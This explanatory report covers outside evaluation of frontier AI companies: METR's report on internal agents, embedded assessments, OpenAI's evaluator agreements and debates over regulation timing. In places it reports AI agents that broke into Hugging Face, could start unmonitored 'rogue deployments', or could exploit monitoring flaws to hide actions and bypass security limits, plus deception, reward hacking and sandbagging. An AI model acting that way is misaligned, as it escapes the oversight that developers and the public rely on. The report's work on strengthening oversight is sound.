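METR warned about agents inside AI companies two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study published on 19 May, assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, such as how they used those models.

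METR examined what the models could do, whether they behaved as their developers intended, and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

This claim is about what agents could have started, and it may be true even if none of them tried. The Hugging Face attack makes it more plausible. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so they were not fully a rogue deployment, but for a week after the attack OpenAI did not know what they had done.

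The companies could redact the report. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This disclosure is useful because readers who cannot see the missing evidence can at least learn whether it mattered.

The report's main weakness is its timing. It covers 16 February to 16 March and came out about two months later. AI is changing fast enough in 2026 that companies could have changed both their models and their monitoring by then. Anyone who wants to know how safe a company's agents are today needs to check more often.

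### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production, have long accepted on-site inspectors.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives several reasons for evaluators to work on site at an AI company. The company can show them sensitive material on its premises that it would not send to them. They can examine the live systems instead of a description, and ask the people who built the systems about anything odd they find. They can also begin investigating an incident sooner because they already know the systems and have an agreement in place.

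METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The assessment was small, but it addressed a clear question, and each successful attack was hard to dispute.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was harder. OpenAI first gave the three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators were open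 about this, but the finer details of their account deserve some caution.

METR and Redwood also each had one researcher test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer. They found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

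The terms of this review favoured OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. UK AISI likewise could not verify the repairs to GPT-5.5.

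On 12 September, after these incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

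Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This is reasonable for a security flaw, since an early report could help attackers. But there needs to be a deadline, because otherwise a company could delay a damaging report indefinitely.

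### Seven questions about the design

A promise of access leaves most of the arrangement open. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* divides the design into seven questions and recommends an answer to each:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
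| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, plus a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
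| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if nobody acts |

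The first three subjects concern internal use. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the agents' important actions and reliably flag harmful ones, and whether staff follow up. For limits on agents, they would check what each agent is allowed to do and try to get it past those limits. For alignment, they would test models for deception and reward hacking at every stage of development, and ask whether current methods are likely to work on more capable models.

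The most demanding recommendation is that evaluators stay continuously, though the paper accepts repeated shorter visits where this isn't yet feasible. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood were testing it, so part of their review was out of date before they finished. A permanent team could follow such changes and check fixes. But it might come to share its hosts' views, a risk that Koivula and Tlaie's funding plan tries to reduce by rotating assessors.

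The paper proposes that developers give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers tell evaluators that reason. Without this rule, evaluators would have to know in advance which documents exist and argue for access to each one.

Developers have reason to worry about leaks, especially when evaluators work on site and may see secrets by accident. A company can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, control what leaves the building and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or leads to a lawsuit. Clear rules for redaction and legal disclosure can make the consequences more predictable, but an assessment would have little value if its findings could never embarrass the company.

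The paper would also require the developer to make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings, and to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. This would address the Belfer Center's complaint that the public seldom learns what companies do about adverse findings.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The assessors could also talk to the staff responsible for the work. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement six companies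 signed in September.

Each assessor has its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Material it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and saved versions, training data, test results, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Saved versions and records of training, tests and monitoring from that run |
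| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity, through Goodfire's own software |

Apollo Research has the largest known embedded team. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They can query intermediate versions of a model and read its reasoning and rewards from training. Access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

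*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not findings it merely dislikes, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

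Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and office space, and must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

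Transluce has editorial control, though non-public information may be redacted. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee.

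OpenAI chose the training run and agreed with METR on access, and METR can set its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators would ideally have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

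Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not replace an outside check.

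### Is this employee-like access?

Several AI safety researchers said that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

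OpenAI selects which of its employees Apollo's assessors may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a serious worry with the assessors without OpenAI knowing first, which could discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from.

OpenAI also drew criticism from three safety employees it had dismissed, who later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Former employees may resent the company, but Korbak had seen first-hand what such investigators need.

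Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what the assessors examine or give each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

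Both accounts can be true, because access can be deep within a narrow area. But Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI is only partly right about standards. The industry has not agreed on any, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce will use the forum's standard to document the terms it worked under.

The agreements meet some of the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do freely after their review of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce can go to the board committee, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The agreements fall furthest short on duration, because they last six weeks or four months and the paper recommends continuous assessment.

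The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. Internal use is dangerous partly because the public cannot see it, and Transluce's public report will leave internal models out. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the abilities of unreleased models from its rivals. It could still do that if it delayed publication of the results until the model's release, or let Transluce describe a fault without describing the model's abilities.

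Even so, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. He hopes they will lead to the access Altman promised. Transluce's report should be a good early indication of whether they will, since it will show how often OpenAI refused requests for more access.

### From access to evidence

Even an evaluator with an employee's access might learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make such access produce useful results. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had too few people to read a huge amount of material and could not run experiments on the model involved. METR's lone employee at Anthropic had a narrower task and could test each suspected weakness by attacking it.

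Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising embedded evaluations around the developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could disprove any of these claims, which makes them better to examine than the broader question of whether OpenAI is safe.

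The last two claims depend on each other. Finding no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use is good evidence only if Apollo's search would have found an attempt. One way to check is to plant known examples in the records and count how many the monitors catch. Suppose they catch 9 out of 10. If a model had made three real attempts, the chance of missing all three would be 0.1^3, or 1 in 1,000.

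That calculation assumes that real attempts are as easy to spot as planted ones and that each miss is independent of the others. METR and Redwood's review found a weakness that gives reason to doubt both assumptions. A model that discovered it could have hidden hundreds of actions in a row, however well the monitors did on the planted examples.

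## Why do developers ask for time to test before regulation?

Outside evaluators are still working out how to check developers' safety claims, and developers' own tests are often unreliable. Some companies and politicians have concluded that governments should wait for this science to mature before writing binding rules. Waiting would delay the law for every model, possibly for years, while companies keep releasing new ones. Asking for a few more weeks to test a particular model before launch is a different request, because it delays only that product and mostly hurts its developer.

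People who take the dangers of AI very seriously have argued for waiting to regulate, as have people who mainly want fewer rules. Several of them changed their minds in 2026.

### Sunak's speech of October 2023

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made a well-known case for delaying regulation. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme case, people could lose control of it completely. His government still chose "not to rush to regulate", he said, because Britain would always presume in favour of innovation and because nobody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

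In the same speech, Sunak said that developers should not be "marking their own homework". He said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, even though they did not always understand what the models could become capable of and were competing to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced the AI Safety Institute (today's UK AISI) to examine new types of AI.

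This is a stronger position than leaving the industry alone, because the waiting period has a purpose and the government does some of the learning itself. But Sunak did not say how the government would know when it understood enough to legislate.

The business group CBI (2023) welcomed Rishi Sunak's refusal to rush regulation, though it also wanted support for "immediate effective governance". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that we do not understand AI. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called this claim "overly bleak", because researchers had already done a great deal to explain how AI works and to reduce its social and ethical risks. He was right about many familiar harms, but Sunak's claim was more plausible for the abilities of models that did not yet exist.

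### The arguments for waiting

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why a company worried about AI would hold back from asking for binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, but it did not know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have created pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers.

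Later experience with benchmarks supports him. If a law passed in 2024 had used SWE-bench Verified to decide which models needed stricter safeguards, regulators would have relied on a test that OpenAI later found to be seriously faulty. Developers would also have had a reason to train for a high or low score, whichever the law rewarded.

Even a sound measure can go out of date. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, objects that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 has this problem. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. But Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. If the amount halved every year, a model that needs 10^25 calculations today would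 need an eighth as many in three years and fall below the threshold. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic therefore wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities.

Another argument is that developers know more than regulators. At Bletchley, Elon Musk of xAI suggested that companies were better placed to uncover problems and could share their findings with lawmakers. Rappler quotes him as telling reporters that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". Amodei similarly argues that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both ineffective and burdensome, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. This is a good reason for lawmakers to consult developers, but governments could also require companies to provide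 the information, which would be more reliable than waiting for them to share it.

Rules can also favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on a $5 million audit, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would spend half. Early rules could therefore protect today's leading companies from competition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replies that frontier rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories that develop the most capable models. This largely answers the objection, which is more about whom a law should cover than when to pass it.

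Finally, developers worry that rivals abroad may not wait. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). The company asked how America could have won the Space Race if state regulations had held up work on transistors. It wanted California to align its rules with national and international standards rather than abandon regulation. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so relying on a national standard meant waiting for one.

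President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei shares that fear, but his response is to call for blocking exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He thinks this would preserve America's lead and give its companies time to develop their models more carefully. The case for lighter rules based on competition therefore depends on how large that lead is and whether export controls can protect it.

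### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The case for waiting draws on a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, society can easily change its direction but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. OpenAI had a small version of this problem when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o after users had grown attached to it.

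Amodei mentions Collingridge's dilemma when he explains why Anthropic held back in 2023 and 2024. The dilemma is that a government that acts early lacks evidence about a technology's effects, but one that waits for the evidence may then find it much harder to act. Only the lack of early evidence favours waiting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, this favours rules that a regulator can update and counts against any release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

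The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Its 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprotected. This problem is worse than the one Collingridge described because AI develops so quickly that researchers may still be studying one generation of models when companies release the next.

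People who favour waiting tend to think that an early law would prevent little harm, while their opponents think that even a crude one would prevent a good deal. An example with invented figures shows why this matters, though nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that waiting a year would cut the chance of a badly designed law from 50 to 30 percent, and that a bad law would cost $10 billion. Waiting is then worth $2 billion. But if even a crude law would have removed a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster during that year, waiting also costs $5 billion.

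Passing a law also takes time, so the wait for regulation is longer than the wait for evidence. Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If Congress starts only once the evidence is conclusive, the law could arrive several years later.

### Objections to waiting

Nobody has said when the wait for regulation should end. Sunak set no date, and almost three years after his speech UK AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. Anthropic made its support for stricter rules conditional on the risks becoming more definite, which is hard to measure. Regulation cannot wait for complete tests either, because, as European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at Bletchley, nobody could ever test complex algorithms exhaustively. She concluded that developers must act swiftly when problems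 occur, both before and after release.

A delay in regulation can have a fixed end and give the public something in exchange. In June 2026, a group of Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year during that time. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

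Anthropic can reply that it did eventually call for binding rules. Amodei did so in June 2026, writing that the risks were "clearly here" and citing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that the company was not using uncertainty as an excuse to delay regulation indefinitely. But Anthropic decided for itself when the evidence was sufficient. Amodei also worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, so even by his account, governments had waited too long.

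The companies asking for time also control most of the evidence, so a company that dislikes regulation could prolong the uncertainty by studying a risk slowly or saying little about it. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, suggests that Congress ask companies to say under oath whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety results.

Anthropic supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025. These laws would help scientists and the public understand the risks better, and lawmakers could use the information to write more precise rules later. This was a reasonable way to use the time, but most of the information still comes from the companies.

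Companies can also withdraw the voluntary promises that are supposed to protect the public in the meantime. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

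Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If a careful company stops alone, less careful rivals may overtake it and leave the public no safer. But this is also one of the best arguments for a law, because a law would bind the rivals too. Amodei himself argued in November that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

Unreliable tests are a reason to delay releasing models as well as passing laws. According to the UK government, participants at one of the Bletchley roundtables said that the burden of proving safety should stay with those who sell AI. If a developer must show that its model is safe enough, poor tests make it harder to justify a release. The argument for waiting assumes instead that a government must first show that the model is dangerous, in which case poor tests make it harder to justify a rule.

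Perhaps the most practical objection is that a law doesn't have to set a technical standard. It can require developers to publish their safety policies, report accidents or let outsiders test their models, and leave the choice of tests to a body that can change them. Anthropic's June proposal would require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious safety incidents within 15 days, and neither requirement depends on any benchmark being accurate.

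The leading developers now largely accept this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois. But flexible rules have their own difficulties, some of which support the developers' original caution. In comments on OpenAI's plan for a national framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later had still not settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report. A law on AI incidents could have the same problem.

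A requirement can also become a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports tightly enough to stop an uncooperative company from gaming them. thezvi also claims that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. Independent audits would make the reports harder to game.

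### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI moved towards binding rules gradually. In June 2026, Sam Altman went to Washington to argue against requiring government approval before a release. He instead asked Congress for more money and scientists for the Commerce Department's testing programme, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). OpenAI's plan from the same month would make evaluation by the department's testing centre mandatory, but the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the centre could not block a release. A developer could also go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, which might happen often because its budget is small.

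OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described state laws as a route to a common national standard, though a year earlier the company had warned Newsom about a patchwork of them. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and said "the greater risk now is waiting too long".

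Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on qualifying independent safety assessors and one on rules for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, but he said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI's request to Congress included evaluation gates before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

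Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's motive for seeking stricter rules in California, since such rules can also keep competitors out. The timing is another reason for caution. OpenAI made its September call after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and when some regulation already looked likely. But a rule can be good even if a company supports it partly out of self-interest, and the exemption for small developers would limit the damage to competition.

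Anthropic had supported only transparency laws in 2025, but it went further in June 2026, when Amodei proposed that qualified third parties should test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to how aviation regulators inspect aircraft.

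On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, which would give researchers more time for safety tests. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

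Anthropic wants regulation to get time for testing, although companies once cited the need for more testing as a reason to postpone regulation. A company that takes this time alone may fall behind, and Anthropic's own first steps show how strong that pressure is. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it plans to try a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose on everyone.

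OpenAI has the same problem. It said that pausing its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November it responded with a different proposal, that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

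The two companies' November proposals and the White House Accord of September differ mainly in who would have the power to enforce them:

| | OpenAI, November | Anthropic, November | White House Accord, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards agreed among laboratories | Federal law, with states free to go further | Voluntary commitments |
| Who checks | Not specified | Government agencies or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators | Internal and external auditors |
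| Who can stop a model | Not specified | The government, under set conditions | No outside body with binding power |

OpenAI's November essay does not withdraw its September call for a law, but it gives governments no specific role. It proposes defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning. If Congress wrote this measure into law now, it could make the mistake that supporters of waiting feared.

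Some politicians think both companies ask for too little. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Trump still opposes binding limits. He accepts some role for government and signed an executive order on AI, which Amodei welcomed as a small step. He also brought six companies together for the September accord. But he has encouraged "self-policing" and objected to anything that could hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He sees AI as vital to competing with other countries and to the stock market.

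Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House by Wiblin's count. They need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Even if every Democrat voted for it, they would need 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the party.

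## What testing do laws and agreements now require?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU comes closest to requiring independent tests, through a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish their safety policies and follow them, although Illinois will also require yearly audits. Six American companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

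| Instrument | Whom does it cover? | Must testing come before release? | Must an outsider do it? | What must companies publish? | Who can stop a release? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Yes | Yes under the Code, with two exceptions | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where necessary | The company; the European Commission can order a recall | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
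| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | No set tests, but a report is due by release | No | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Only the company | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent assessors and AI auditors | No | No | No model test results | Only the company | Still bills in early September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No | As in California | Only the company | From January 2027 |
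| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Only for a yearly audit of compliance | As in California, plus a summary of the audit | Only the company | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | No | No | Nothing | Only the company | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | No set tests | Yes, to assess the company's controls | Nothing under its four main commitments | Only the company | Signed September 2026, with first deadlines in December |

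### Auditing a company and testing a model

Two of these laws and agreements require an outside check mainly of the company. An audit of procedures examines whether a developer does what it has promised, such as running certain tests before each release and acting on the results. A test of a model examines what the model can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold, so a developer can pass an audit and fail a model test, or the reverse.

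OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have passed an audit of procedures, because the company ran its usual checks. None of those checks tested for sycophancy, so running them did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model.

No test of a finished model could have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but someone who examined how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents would have had a better chance of finding the weakness.

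Some assessments combine the two methods. METR, for example, tested one of Anthropic's procedures, its system for monitoring its agents, by trying to defeat it. Such an attempt provides much stronger evidence than a document stating that the company has a monitoring system, but a law that requires "audits" does not necessarily require one.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act, but can show its compliance in another way.

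The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Amodei worries instead that dangerous models will eventually need too little computing power to reach such thresholds. If both concerns prove right, the threshold would cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

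Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four kinds of risk are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
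- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also sets standards for the tests. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must also attack the safeguards if the release decision depends on them. These rules address several of the weaknesses that make a low score hard to trust, and don't depend on any particular benchmark.

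Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires qualified independent outsiders to evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, which the Code calls the "safe reference model". To use this exception, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known change that could materially increase the risk.

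This exception sensibly spares developers a full outside evaluation for every small update. But the company makes the comparison itself, and it can compare only the differences it knows about. The exception might well have covered the GPT-4o update, for example. Sycophancy is also not among the Code's four compulsory risks, although companies must consider risks to public mental health when they look for other risks.

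The second exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It can then proceed without an evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could need this exception quite often because qualified evaluators are scarce. They might also have trouble finding one because the terms they offer are unattractive.

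The Code requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. It sets no fixed minimum, but gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the time in that example. A shorter period does not automatically break the rule, and a company could argue that the evaluator already had suitable tests.

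The rules call for more access than most outside evaluators get today. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's internal activity, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse their tests without permission. This matters because a developer that knew the questions could train its next model to answer them well.

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and that reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. An organisation that got most of its income from one developer's fees would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether an evaluator would qualify if the developer kept the right to block publication, as OpenAI did for parts of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

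The Code has stricter rules on publication once a model is on the market. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to a version with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. The exception for models at least as safe as an earlier one also applies here.

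Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change that judgement and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. For the public, the company has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove commercially sensitive details from the summary.

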